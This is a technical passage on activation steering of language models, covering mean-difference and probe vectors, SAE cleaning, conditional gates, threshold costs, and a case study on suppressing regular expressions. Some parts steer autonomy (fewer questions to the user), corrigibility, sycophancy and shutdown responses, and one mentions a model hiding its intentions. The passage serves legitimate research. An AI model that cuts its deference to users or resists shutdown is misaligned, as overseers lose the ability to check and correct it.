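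In the example with s and d, that supposedly precise push is (1, −1), the same vector that disturbed d. Whether it disturbs d in a real model depends on how later layers read d, which can't be determined from the activations alone. If those layers use x₂, the push (1, −1) changes the value they read and (1, 0) does not. If they take the dot product with (1, 1), the reverse is true.

*Parasite Features* (2026) reports a more extreme mismatch, in which some directions in pretrained models steer the output (for example, by changing whether a verb is singular or plural) but do not distinguish between inputs. The class averages might not differ along such a direction, so neither a probe nor a mean difference can reliably find it.

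### Evidence for the mean difference

In two well-known comparisons from 2023, mean differences changed the output more effectively than probe weights did. One comparison came from work on inference-time intervention, a method for making answers more truthful that uses probes to choose attention heads (components that move information between tokens) and then shifts the activations at those heads. The other came from Marks and Tegmark's study of directions that separate true statements from false ones. Wattenberg and Viégas cite both as cases of this discrepancy.

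Later studies often use a probe for detection and a mean difference for steering. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) examined 100 requests with a mildly awkward premise. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied to 42 of them with a clarifying question. A logistic regression probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which ones with a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy over the two classes) of up to 0.87. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, which had not written the replies, reached 0.72, so part of the signal comes from some prompts being ambiguous.

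For steering, Jalal-Kamali computed the mean difference on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. The share of clarifying questions was 40% with no push, 0% with the strongest negative push, and 86% with the strongest positive push.

The mean difference was also more stable. Its vectors from the two halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Ridge regression separated the test requests about equally well, but its two directions had a similarity of only 0.29. With 50 examples in 8,192 dimensions, many different directions separate the classes, so training on different examples can greatly change a probe's direction without affecting its score.

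*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied the same combination to reasoning models' decisions about whether to call a tool. Probes predicted the decision before the model had written anything, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models and both benchmarks in the main experiments. Adding the mean difference reversed up to 79% of decisions not to call a tool, and subtracting it reversed up to 58% of decisions to call one. But accurate detection did not ensure control. On one benchmark, subtracting the mean difference from GLM-Z1-9B's activations changed only 9–11% of decisions at every strength.

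Neither study tried the probe's weights as a steering vector. *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared probe weights with the mean difference on Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 prompts for each of six concepts. The success rate, defined as the increase in the share of outputs that go in the desired direction, averaged 19% for the mean difference and 10% for the probe. The mean difference did better on four concepts, tied on one, and did worse by one prompt on the sixth.

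### Cleaning a concept vector with an SAE

The main purpose of Zhao and colleagues' experiment was to test whether an SAE can remove noise from either kind of vector. Their method changes the training activations before computing the vector:

1. Collect activations for equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and encode them with an SAE.
2. Score each latent by the gap between its average values in the two sets, divided by the sum of its variances in those sets.
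3. Choose the k latents with the highest scores, multiply their values by a factor between 10 and 100, and leave all other latents as they are.
4. Run the decoder and add back the SAE's reconstruction error.
5. Train a probe or compute the mean difference on the altered activations.

The resulting vector works like any other, so the SAE is not needed during generation. Nearly everything cancels when the original activation is compared with the altered one. If r is the multiplier and gapᵢ the signed difference in latent i's average value, then

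new mean difference = old mean difference + (r − 1) × (sum of gapᵢdᵢ over the chosen latents)

The method therefore leaves the noise in place and outweighs it with the decoder directions of the chosen latents. These are the success rates on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Concept | Probe | Cleaned probe | Mean difference | Cleaned mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Corrigibility | 6% | 20% | 28% | 30% |
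| Myopic reward | 14% | 18% | 12% | 18% |
| Amazon reviews | 18% | 22% | 38% | 44% |
| Political speech | 12% | 22% | 20% | 36% |
| Twitter sentiment | −2% | 8% | −2% | 2% |

Cleaning raised the probe's average success rate from 10% to 19% and the mean difference's from 19% to 26%, so the cleaned probe did about as well as the uncleaned mean difference. Ratings of how well the outputs stayed on topic hardly changed on average. When the researchers instead amplified the latents outside the chosen group, success usually fell, which supports their explanation.

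Individual gains are less certain, because a single prompt changes the success rate by two percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also tried seven values of k and five multipliers on Llama, and found no simple relation between these settings and success. The cleaned vectors therefore have 35 chances to do well, while the plain ones have one. Unless the settings are chosen on separate prompts, part of the improvement will come from picking the luckiest of the 35 results.

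### Sending a probe's weights through the decoder

Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, uses the SAE at a different point. The model is Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, acting as an agent that can run code, search the web, handle files or ask the user for help. The procedure for each of five traits, such as autonomy, is:

1. Write pairs of prompts that call for much or little of the trait (1,520 pairs for all traits together), and record the activations at the last token.
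2. Encode them with nine SAEs from different layers, and keep the SAE whose latents differ most between the two sets.
3. Train a ridge regression probe on the latents, which gives each latent i a weight cᵢ.
4. Multiply every decoder direction by its latent's weight and add them up: v = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …
5. Add αv to the activations at that SAE's layer.

These SAEs keep only the 64 to 128 most active latents on each token, so amplifying any other latent inside the SAE may have no effect. Adding a vector to the residual stream avoids this limit. The weights also show which latents contribute most to the vector. In the autonomy vector, 48 of the 16,384 latents account for half of the squared length, and a developer could inspect that many.

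With clean latents for s and d, the probe in step 3 would put all its weight on s, and step 4 would return (1, 0), just as the covariance step does. But the cᵢ are still probe weights, so if one latent mixes s and d, the probe will use another to cancel d, and the decoder will add the cancelling part to the activation. Replacing cᵢ with the average gap of each latent would avoid this and give the mean difference of the SAE's reconstructions. The study doesn't compare its method with a plain mean difference, which Yap lists as a limitation, so it doesn't establish that going through the SAE improves steering.

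At α = 2, the autonomy vector reduced questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised other tool calls from 0.30 to 2.10. The probes for two other traits, eagerness to use tools and risk calibration (how boldly the agent acts), used the same SAE and explained 79–80% of the variance in their labels. Their vectors were about equally long and almost at right angles. The tool-use vector increased tool use, while the risk-calibration vector suppressed questions to the user without producing other actions in their place.

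Yap concludes that the risk direction predicts the behaviour without causing it. The matched setup rules out a weaker probe or a worse layer as the explanation. However, Yap calls the direction "causally inert", which is too strong for a vector that clearly changed what the agent did. The direction might also have failed because the probe's weights included distractors. Steering with a mean difference for the same trait could have tested that.

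### Choosing the strength

A value of α means little without the length of the vector it multiplies. Jalal-Kamali scales the mean difference to length 1, so α = 12 is a push of length 12, almost exactly the median length of the activations at that layer (12.1). Esakkiraja and colleagues leave the mean difference at its natural length. They used values of 4, 8 and 12 in most settings but 10, 20 and 30 in one where the activations were much longer. A comparable measure is

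relative strength = α × (length of v) / (median length of the activations)

An unscaled mean difference also has a natural unit, since α = 1 moves the average negative activation to the average positive one. Esakkiraja and colleagues' smallest push was four times this difference, and it changed 2–16% of decisions. Larger effects required stronger pushes, which may have moved the activations well outside their usual range. Those effects are therefore weaker evidence about how the model normally decides, though this matters less to a developer who only wants to change the decisions.

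The length of a push alone doesn't predict when the output will break down. In Yap's experiments, the agent still made tool calls in 74% of scenarios under a tool-use push of length 72, but an autonomy push of length 53, applied one layer later, stopped tool calls entirely. The effect also doesn't always change steadily with α. With the tool-use vector, the agent made no tool calls in more scenarios at α = 2 than with no steering, but in fewer at α = 3.

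Each vector therefore needs its own search. Wu and colleagues used one value for all latents in their AXBENCH benchmark, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose a value for each latent from 20 candidates between 100 and 575. These are clamping values, so they aren't directly comparable with α. A language model scored each reply on whether it was fluent, followed the instruction and included the concept, and the combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. They chose the value using some of the replies and measured the result on others.

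A developer can choose how strongly to push along a mean difference by trying several relative strengths on development prompts, taking the weakest that achieves enough of the desired change, and testing it once on new prompts. Removing the direction instead avoids the need for a strength α. If x is the activation and v is the direction scaled to length 1, replacing x with x − (x·v)v removes the activation's component along v. Jalal-Kamali did this at all 80 layers so that later layers couldn't restore the component, and clarifying questions fell from 21 of 50 to 9 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other.

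### Controls

Any large enough push will change the text, so an experiment has to show that the particular direction matters. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length at the same layer and tokens. Yap's study has no such control. It needs one because it counts a scenario as autonomous if the agent never asks the user for help, which is also true of an agent whose output has collapsed. The rise in useful tool calls is better evidence, since a collapsed agent wouldn't produce it.

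Jalal-Kamali tested a random direction only by removing it from the activations, and removing two directions of equal length can change an activation by different amounts. In 8,192 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically about 1% of its length. Deleting so little should have almost no effect on the behaviour, and the rates stayed at 19 and 23 of 50. A fairer control would delete a component of similar size, or add a random vector of length 12 to match the strongest push.

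A direction for an unrelated concept is a stricter test than a random one, because the model's activations actually vary along it. Esakkiraja and colleagues pushed along a true/false direction taken from logic problems with similar activation norms, and none of the decisions about tools changed.

The replies also need checking. When a user asked to hear the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool controlled the volume, the unsteered Qwen3-4B correctly said that it couldn't play music. With steering, it set the volume to 100, which counts as a successful flip even though the tool call was useless. Fluency ratings would miss this failure, so the evaluation should also measure whether the reply does what the user asked.

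Testing a steered model on other behaviours and unrelated tasks shows how much else the steering changed. Yap measured every vector on all five traits and found that none affected its own trait the most. The vectors' effects overlapped even though the vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, with cosine similarities below 0.09. For a coding assistant, the equivalent test is to compare the pass rates of the steered and unsteered models on ordinary programming problems unrelated to the target.

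## Deciding when to intervene

Steering every token also alters replies that needed no correction. Conditional steering reduces this damage by multiplying the push by a gate g, whose value depends on the activation:

x becomes x + g(x)αv

If g is always 1, this is ordinary steering, and where g is 0 the activation does not change. A developer can choose v by the methods in the previous section and then try different gates with the same vector. Gates differ mainly in whether g is set once per prompt, per token or per coordinate, and in whether it turns steering on and off or varies its strength.

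### One decision per prompt

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced CAST, a method that makes a model refuse harmful requests while it still answers harmless ones. They generated 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each of these 4,050 prompts with a random harmless instruction. At each layer they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt, centred the averages, and took the direction along which they vary most. This direction is the condition vector c. The gate compares an activation with its own projection onto c:

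score = cosine similarity of x and (x·c / c·c)c

g = 1 if the score is above θ, and 0 otherwise

The score is the absolute cosine similarity of x and c, apart from a tanh function that Lee and colleagues add in practice, so x and −x score the same. Harmful prompts may score higher than harmless ones at one layer and lower at another, so a grid search on labelled prompts chooses the layer, the threshold θ and the direction of the inequality. *PatchBench* (2026) repeats this search with thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001, and *C-ΔΘ* (2026) limits it to the first 15 layers. Together, these ranges and the two inequality directions would give about 30,000 combinations. The best combination will therefore perform somewhat better on the search data than on new prompts, which are needed for a fair estimate.

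Once the gate opens, CAST adds the refusal vector at every later step. In one example, the refusal vector alone made Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B decline to name two countries that use the euro. With the gate, the model answered, but it incorrectly gave the European Union as the first country.

According to *C-ΔΘ*, which uses the official code, the check runs only while the model processes the prompt. This adds very little computation, but the gate can't be triggered by a problem that first appears in the reply.

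### A probe's output as the strength

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS; Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) replaced the switch with a probability that changes from token to token. DSAS trains a logistic regression probe at every layer it steers, using examples of the unwanted behaviour as positives and neutral texts that steering should not change as negatives. The probe's probability for a token's activation is the gate g(x), which scales the steering, so a token with a probability of 0.9 is steered at 90% of full strength. If a layer contains little information about the target, its probe will give values near 0.5 everywhere, and every token will be steered at about half strength. DSAS can skip layers whose probes fall below a chosen accuracy.

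The probe trains on the average activation of each text but acts on single tokens. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on averages because they had no labels for tokens, and a harmful sentence can begin harmlessly. Since the score is linear, a text's score is the average of its token scores, but the scores of single tokens vary much more than these averages. If the token scores of harmless texts were normally distributed with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 4, 31% of those tokens would score above zero and get more than half of the push. They report that the probe's probabilities are well calibrated, but a developer should check this on individual tokens for each new target.

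### A gate for each coordinate

When a gate of either kind opens, it lets through the whole vector. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two further gates that act on each coordinate of the activation separately:

x becomes x + αg(x)(m₁ ⊙ m₂(x) ⊙ v)

Here ⊙ multiplies vectors coordinate by coordinate, and m₁ and m₂ contain only zeros and ones.

The first gate, m₁, is fixed before generation. It keeps a coordinate only if its AUROC for separating the two classes is more than seven standard errors from 0.5. The AUROC must therefore be below 0.39 or above 0.61 with 700 examples per class, and below 0.46 or above 0.54 with 5,000.

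The second gate, m₂, fits a normal distribution to the coordinate's values in each class. It allows the push only when the current value is more likely under the unwanted class's distribution. If both distributions have the same spread, the cut-off is midway between their averages. For example, if the coordinate averages 2 in the unwanted class and 0 in the other, the gate allows the push only for values above 1.

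Fereidouni and colleagues tested CAST and DSAS with and without these gates. They used 5,000 examples per class for toxicity and 700 per class for each of seven concepts, such as "baby" and "church". The table gives the lowest rate of unwanted output at any strength α that kept side effects within set limits. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%. The probability of the correct answer on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, could fall by at most 3%. The concept columns give the rate as a share of the unsteered model's rate.

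| Method | Toxic, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic, Qwen-3 1.7B | Concept, Gemma-3 4B | Concept, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% | 100% | 100% |
| CAST | 3.70% | 3.56% | 65% | 67% |
| DSAS | 3.52% | 4.06% | 68% | 66% |
| CAST with GAPS | 2.14% | 2.12% | 49% | 61% |
| DSAS with GAPS | 0.48% | 2.32% | 53% | 59% |

CAST and DSAS perform about equally here. On Gemma's toxicity, they differ by nine continuations out of 5,000. Varying the steering strength continuously, as DSAS does, therefore has no clear advantage in this comparison over switching it on or off, as CAST does. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS outperforms CAST, so the ranking may depend on the setup.

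The coordinate gates helped in all eight comparisons, and m₂ accounts for most of the gain. The fall from 3.52% to 0.48% comes from the same setting that Fereidouni and colleagues used to choose the cut-off of seven standard errors. But cut-offs from five to nine gave rates between 0.40% and 0.70%, so the choice of cut-off explains little of the fall.

The success is slightly odd, because a single coordinate of the residual stream should have no special meaning. Coordinates in these models may carry usable information about toxicity, or the benefit may come just from not steering an activation further once it has moved far enough. Applying the same gates after a random rotation of the activation space would help distinguish these explanations.

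### A strength learned from completions

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the strength for its effect on the output instead of for detection. Their method, CLAS, makes it a linear function of the activation:

x becomes x + (c·x + c₀)v

The strength can be negative or very large, so it is more general than a gate. Training has two stages. First, 50 to 200 labelled prompts provide v at every layer. Then v stays fixed, and ten prompts with completions that show the desired behaviour provide c and c₀, which training adjusts to make those completions more probable. For Llama-3.1-8B this means fitting about 131,000 numbers to ten completions, so the test on new prompts matters a lot. The table gives the average success over eleven tasks with 50 test prompts each, using mean differences for v:

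| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 69.0% | 74.6% | 75.9% | 46.8% |
| DSAS | 67.7% | 73.7% | 73.8% | 48.1% |
| CLAS | 82.2% | 87.2% | 77.5% | 58.6% |

CLAS was also faster to tune, taking 195 seconds on average on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3,910 seconds to search for a fixed strength by generating and grading replies. With vectors from another kind of probe, CLAS gained most on tasks such as step-by-step arithmetic and translation, and almost nothing on positive sentiment, where a fixed strength already worked.

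DSAS looks useless in this table because a gate helps mainly when it leaves other prompts alone, and every test prompt here calls for the steered behaviour. Hsu and colleagues measured side effects separately, by steering towards one task and testing on all eleven. When they steered towards refusing toxic requests, or towards dropping refusals, CLAS was about as disruptive as steering at a fixed strength. CLAS's training data contain no replies that should stay unchanged, so the loss doesn't reward leaving other requests alone. A developer could add ordinary prompts to the training data, paired with the model's own unsteered replies.

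A learned strength can also make up for a poor direction. With random vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, steering succeeded 25% of the time at a fixed strength and 63% of the time when CLAS learned the strength. Success with CLAS is therefore weak evidence that the vector v represents the target.

### Following the text so far

The gates described so far treat each decision separately. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) built one with a short memory. They fix the share of tokens that a method may steer and ask which tokens it should steer. To build v, they find the ten SAE latents whose activations differ most between 200 texts with the behaviour and 200 without, then add up those latents' decoder directions. They calibrate the gate on another 100 texts.

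At each token the gate measures a, the activation's alignment with the desired behaviour, in standard deviations from its usual value. It then computes

e = 0.75 − a

ē = 0.8 × (previous ē) + 0.2e

probability of steering = p₀ + e + 0.2ē, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The error e is how far the current token falls short of the desired alignment, and ē is a running average of recent errors. Calibration sets p₀ so that the method uses up its budget. A simpler version without memory steers the least aligned tokens.

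In tests on toxicity, fear and sadness, both versions changed the output more than any other gate with the same budget. At the smallest budgets, they achieved two to three times the effect of steering random tokens. For the two emotions, the version with memory achieved 89–92% of the full effect while steering about half of the tokens. Eshraghi and colleagues also steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity on ordinary instructions, and had two language models compare each reply with the unsteered one:

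| Tokens steered | Preferred to unsteered (GPT-5 mini / Claude Sonnet 4.6) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 |
| Half, at random | 50% / 52% | 30.2 |
| Half, least aligned | 57% / 56% | 24.5 |
| Half, with memory | 56% / 56% | 23.9 |
| All | 43% / 45% | 41.2 |

Choosing the tokens well clearly matters, but the memory adds little in this test because of the settings. An error that persists at size e eventually gets a response of 1.2e, only slightly more than the 1.02e for an error that alternates between e and −e. The running average also covers only about the last five tokens, so the gate responds to a phrase rather than a whole answer.

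A fixed budget works better for experiments than for suppressing something rare. A gate with a 20% budget steers about a fifth of the tokens even when none should be steered. For rare targets, a developer would do better to fix the threshold and let the number of steered tokens vary.

### An SAE latent as its own gate

Clamping an SAE latent to zero is already conditional steering, because it changes nothing on tokens where the latent is inactive. The encoder and threshold determine when the intervention applies, and the latent's value f sets its strength.

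Projecting out a direction has no such threshold. It removes the activation's entire component along that direction, which is rarely zero. In the earlier example, clamping the latent to zero changed the activation (3, 1, 2) to (1, 1, 1). Projecting out the latent's decoder direction d = (1, 0, 0.5) removes more and gives (−0.2, 1, 0.4). For the activation (2, 0.8, 2), the encoder's score z is 1.2, below the threshold of 1.5, so clamping changes nothing, but projection changes the activation to (−0.4, 0.8, 0.8).

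The two methods differ because projection measures the activation along d itself. It therefore treats anything else that adds to this activation as the target, whereas the encoder can cancel such distractors. Projection also removes whatever component ordinary text has along d. A gentler version moves the component to the average of the negative examples instead of to zero. But projection needs neither a threshold nor a strength, and it can't miss a weak signal because the signal falls just short of a cut-off.

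An SAE's threshold balances accurate reconstruction against keeping few latents active, and doesn't account for the harm a wrong intervention could do. A developer can apply a different cut-off, since z is available on every token. The choice of cut-off matters most when the clamp is negative. If f is 1.6, clamping to zero moves the activation by 1.6d, while clamping to −20 (as Farrell and colleagues did to remove biology knowledge) moves it by 21.6d. A false alarm that does little harm when clamping to zero could spoil a sentence when clamping to −20.

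### Setting the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the target is about to appear, M the cost of letting it through and F the cost of steering needlessly. Steering is worthwhile when pM exceeds (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the probability threshold for steering is 1/11, or about 0.09. If steering prevents the target behavior only half of the time, it averts only half of that harm on average, and the threshold rises to 1/6, or about 0.17.

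These are thresholds on the real probability. A probe that trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives overstates it when the target is rare. If a share π of real tokens is positive, then

real odds = probe's odds × π / (1 − π)

provided that the positives and negatives otherwise resemble the training data. A threshold of 0.09 means odds of 0.1. With π = 1%, the probe's odds must reach 9.9, which is a probability of 0.91. Leaving out this correction would open the gate far too often. Fereidouni and colleagues' second gate also treats both classes as equally likely, and they suggest a lower figure for the unwanted class where most text is harmless.

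Where the probabilities are unreliable, one can compare thresholds by their measured errors and choose the one that minimises

πM × (miss rate) + (1 − π)F × (false-alarm rate)

Suppose a loose threshold misses 10% of positives and fires on 2% of negatives, while a strict one misses 30% and fires on 0.1%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm (M = 10, F = 1), the two have about the same expected loss per token when 1% of tokens are positive (0.030 for the loose threshold and 0.031 for the strict one). When the share of positives, π, is 0.1%, the strict threshold's expected loss is about a fifth of the loose one's (0.004 against 0.021).

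Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes a lot of ordinary text. If a gate never fires on 3,000 independent tokens, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-alarm rate is still 0.1%. Tokens from the same conversation aren't independent, so the sample should cover many conversations.

A high score can also come from an input unlike anything in the training data, because a linear score keeps growing with distance from the boundary. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate gate that measures how close a prompt's activation is to the examples used to build the steering method. Steering weakens or stops when the prompt is farther from these examples than most of a held-out set of familiar prompts. This protects unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, but it is risky for a safety target, because a new kind of attack may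 also look unfamiliar and turn the steering off.

### False alarms over a whole answer

If errors are independent, a gate that fires wrongly on 0.1% of tokens will do so at least once in about 63% of 1,000-token answers. To reduce that to 5%, the error rate would have to be about one token in 20,000.

Real errors tend to cluster, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and some topics resemble the target throughout. In each case below the gate fires wrongly on one token in 1,000 overall:

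| Pattern of false alarms | Answers touched | Steered tokens per touched answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 1.6 |
| In runs of 20 tokens | 5% | about 20 |
| Confined to 1% of answers | 1% | 100 |

Clustering therefore leaves most answers unaffected and concentrates the damage in a few. Steering one token needlessly may have no visible effect, but steering 100 could ruin the reply. The average rate per token doesn't show this, so a test should report both columns of the table. It should also check what the requests behind the affected answers have in common, since a user who often asks about a topic that triggers needless steering may get a bad reply nearly every time.

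Whether false alarms cluster also determines which remedies work. Requiring two high scores in a row would almost eliminate independent false alarms, because the chance of a consecutive pair in 1,000 tokens is about 0.1%. It would hardly affect false alarms that come in runs of 20, and it would delay every correct intervention by a token.

A second check after the gate can help with both. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, used a classifier to detect questions about shutting down an AI process. Its threshold of 0.45 did best of four values on training data. On new scenarios, the classifier found 75% of the shutdown questions, with eight false alarms. When it fired and the model's answer was to keep the process running, the procedure tried five steering strengths. It accepted the weakest one that changed the answer without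 taking much probability away from the two valid options, and otherwise kept the unsteered output.

None of the false alarms changed an answer, but the procedure also changed few of the answers it was meant to change. It changed the answer in only two of the 96 new shutdown scenarios, each in just one of the two orders in which Davaripour presented the options. The procedure is also easiest to use when the output is a single choice, because testing each steering strength on free text would require generating and judging a new continuation.

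### Gates that fire too late

A gate can classify finished texts very accurately and still open too late to prevent anything. For example, as a model writes `re.fullmatch(r"`, a probe for regular expressions trained on whole programs might score 0.6 after `re`, 0.85 after `.fullmatch` and 0.97 after the opening quotation mark. With a threshold of 0.91, the gate would open only once the pattern has begun, and steering then may leave half a pattern and code that doesn't run. With a threshold of 0.5, it would open in time, but also on many harmless uses of the `re` module. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore tends to make the gate open later.

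AUROC on complete texts doesn't measure whether the gate fires before the target behaviour starts. The lead does: it is the number of tokens between the gate's first firing and the start of the behaviour. To measure it, one runs the gate token by token over unsteered outputs that contain the behaviour, and counts a negative lead as a miss. If too many leads are negative, the remedy that needs the fewest resources is to train on the tokens before the behaviour. Another is to back up and regenerate the unwanted tokens, as in an earlier method that Eshraghi and colleagues describe, but this takes extra computation.

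The choice of layers can delay the intervention by a further token. A gate can affect the current step only if it reads a layer at or before the one it steers. If a probe reads a layer three-quarters of the way through the model and the gate steers the middle layer, the steering can start only at the next token. Eshraghi and colleagues encountered a similar delay with gates based on the model's uncertainty about its next token, because that uncertainty can be computed only after the last layer.

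### Steering that changes the gate's own input

Developers usually train and calibrate a gate on unsteered activations. Once steering begins, the altered activation affects later layers and, through attention, later tokens. The gate then receives activations that differ from those in its training data.

The effect of steering on later probe outputs is sometimes harmless. In DSAS, steering at one layer lowers the probe's output at the next, which weakens the steering there. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues accept this and note that they measured all their results with steering on. Where the number of interventions matters, Eshraghi and colleagues also calibrate with steering on, because a threshold set on unsteered text would produce fewer interventions than intended. On new prompts, the share of steered tokens stayed within 0.04 of the intended share.

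The feedback can also make steering flicker. Eshraghi and colleagues analyse their gate with a simple model in which part of the current score carries over to the next token. Applied to an unwanted behaviour, with half of the score carrying over, a resting score of 2 and a push that lowers the next score by 3, it gives

next score = 0.5 × (current score) + 1 − 3g

If the gate opens when the score exceeds 1, the scores run 2, −1, 0.5, 1.25, −1.4, 0.3, 1.2, so the gate opens on every third token and the tendency returns in between. For their own gate, Eshraghi and colleagues prove that the average stabilizes if the gate's response to errors isn't too strong, but only within this linear approximation. One remedy is to keep steering for the rest of the statement once the gate has opened. Another is to use a high threshold for starting and a low one for stopping.

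More seriously, the push may lower the gate's score without changing what the model goes on to write. If the gate then closes, its log would appear to show a success. Reading the activation before the push removes this direct effect, but earlier steered tokens still influence the score. A parser or judge without access to the gate's scores therefore has to count the prevented cases from the text.

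## A worked case: keeping regular expressions out of generated tests

Benchify's fuzz tests are one of the few cases where researchers have applied an SAE to a problem a company already had. In December 2024, Adam Karvonen, Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin at Tilde Research published *Sieve: SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task*. They reported that SAE latents kept regular expressions out of generated tests with fewer side effects than the alternatives, which included linear probes. The model card for their SAEs and their online discussion with readers explain much of the design, but neither gives scores for success or side effects.

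### What Benchify wanted and had already tried

Benchify needed tests that don't fail on correct programs. It had noticed that the model was more likely to write such a test when it used ordinary string methods instead of regular expressions, though the test might cover less.

The earlier order-number example shows how this can happen. The pattern `[A-Z]{2}-\d{4}` rejects "A1-1234", but the version with string methods accepts it, because Python's `isupper()` ignores digits as long as the text contains a capital letter. The looser check would miss a program that puts a digit in the wrong place. But a slightly too strict pattern fails a correct program, and someone has to investigate a bug that doesn't exist.

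The model also had many other instructions to follow. Benchify's system prompt worked for those but not for the ban on regular expressions, and changing the prompt to enforce the ban made the model neglect other requirements. Marks compares this to whack-a-mole. The Tilde team also tried repeating the ban just before the model started writing, but it didn't help. Pai calls this result very circumstantial evidence.

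Marks guessed that larger models would follow such prompts without any intervention on their activations. The released SAEs are for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from 2024, so anyone with the same problem today should first try a good prompt on a current model.

### How the intervention worked

Tilde Research trained SAEs on layers 8, 10 and 12 of the model's 32, using Stack Overflow text about Python and a set of Python instructions. They are TopK SAEs, which keep only the k largest latent values on each token (k is 64 or 512) and set the rest to zero. A latent for regular expressions therefore has no fixed activation threshold. With k = 64, it might be active at a value of 2 on one token but inactive at the same value on another token where 64 other latents are larger.

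During generation, a short piece of code runs each time the model finishes the chosen layer. One reader of the code reported that it computes the values of the selected latents and shifts the activation along their decoder directions by a corresponding amount. For a single latent, this takes about 16,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for the model itself. Code that computes only a few latents can't determine whether they would rank among the top 64, so it needs a separate cut-off, and choosing a good one requires labelled text.

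Marks was surprised by how few side effects SAE steering had, having expected careful instructions to give finer control. Another reader found this less surprising, because a prompt affects every reply, while clamping a latent to zero changes nothing where the latent is inactive. If steering lowers the share of useful tests by 5 percentage points wherever it acts, and 10% of tests would otherwise contain a regular expression, then steering only those tests gives an average loss of 0.5 points. If a gating error means that 2% of the other tests are steered too, the average loss is about 0.6 points.

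A probe could also supply this gate, so the small side effects are evidence for conditional steering. They favour SAEs over probes only if the probe baseline had an equally good gate.

The method never went into production because, the team explained, Benchify was giving priority to parts of its software unrelated to machine learning. The demonstration also ran on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which is slower than software built for serving many users. One reader suggested getting around this by adding an almost empty layer to the model, in which a single neuron reads the encoder direction and writes the decoder direction. This would increase the computation by only about 3% in a 32-layer model, but the neuron would have to approximate the SAE's activation function. Marks had wanted to see whether Benchify would deploy the system or find an unnoticed flaw, and that question remains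 open.

### Whether good probe data were hard to make

The Tilde team built the datasets it used to train its probes. Marks thought such data was annoying, though not impossible, to make, and that this difficulty had helped the SAE, but put the chance that the team "just got unlucky" with its datasets at about 30%.

The near misses and the need to respond before the pattern starts make the dataset harder to build, but regular expressions are among the easiest targets to label because a parser can find nearly all of them. The monitored model can write its own training examples, and the parser can label them without human help. The earlier scheme of labelling a position by continuing the text many times also becomes cheap. Generating 20 continuations of 30 tokens at each of 500 positions takes 300,000 tokens, which cost $3 at the price assumed in the earlier budget. Someone still has to choose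 varied requests and check the near misses, which might take a day or two.

Marks has argued that interpretability is most useful where something structural prevents researchers from collecting good labels. An example would be a model that hides its intentions well enough to fool every judge. Keeping regular expressions out of generated tests is a poor example of such a labeling problem.

Scarce data is also a less convincing explanation after Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes on 113 datasets and found that SAE probes had no average advantage when examples were few. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of that work, also reports that newer SAE designs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity but don't give better probes in difficult conditions.

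Goodfire objects that recent evaluations mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little change between training and test data, and so may underestimate SAEs. This is only partly fair to Kantamneni and colleagues, who deliberately made their tasks harder. But they started from existing datasets and didn't measure what happens when a researcher has to write the examples from scratch, as the Tilde team did.

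30% now looks too low. Regular expressions are simple enough that a latent may well detect them about as accurately as a good probe does. There is less reason to expect the latent to do much better, unless the probe's training data were poor.

### The probe as detector and as steering direction

According to Marks, the study compared SAEs with probes at both classification and steering. Even with perfect training data, a probe could steer worse than an SAE if the team used the probe's weights as the steering direction instead of the mean difference.

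The opposite error is also possible. A good steering direction will look harmful if a poor gate applies it to tests that needed no correction. Testing gates and directions separately would show which part failed:

| Gate | Direction of the push | What a poor result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent | SAE decoder direction | The latent is a poor match for the target |
| SAE latent | Mean difference | The labelled data give a poor direction |
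| Probe | SAE decoder direction | The probe fires too late or on the wrong tokens |
| Probe | Mean difference | The labelled data may be at fault in both roles |

If the second and third combinations both did as well as the first, there would be little reason to blame the probe data. A developer could then use whichever parts were easiest to obtain.

### Rejecting the output and trying again

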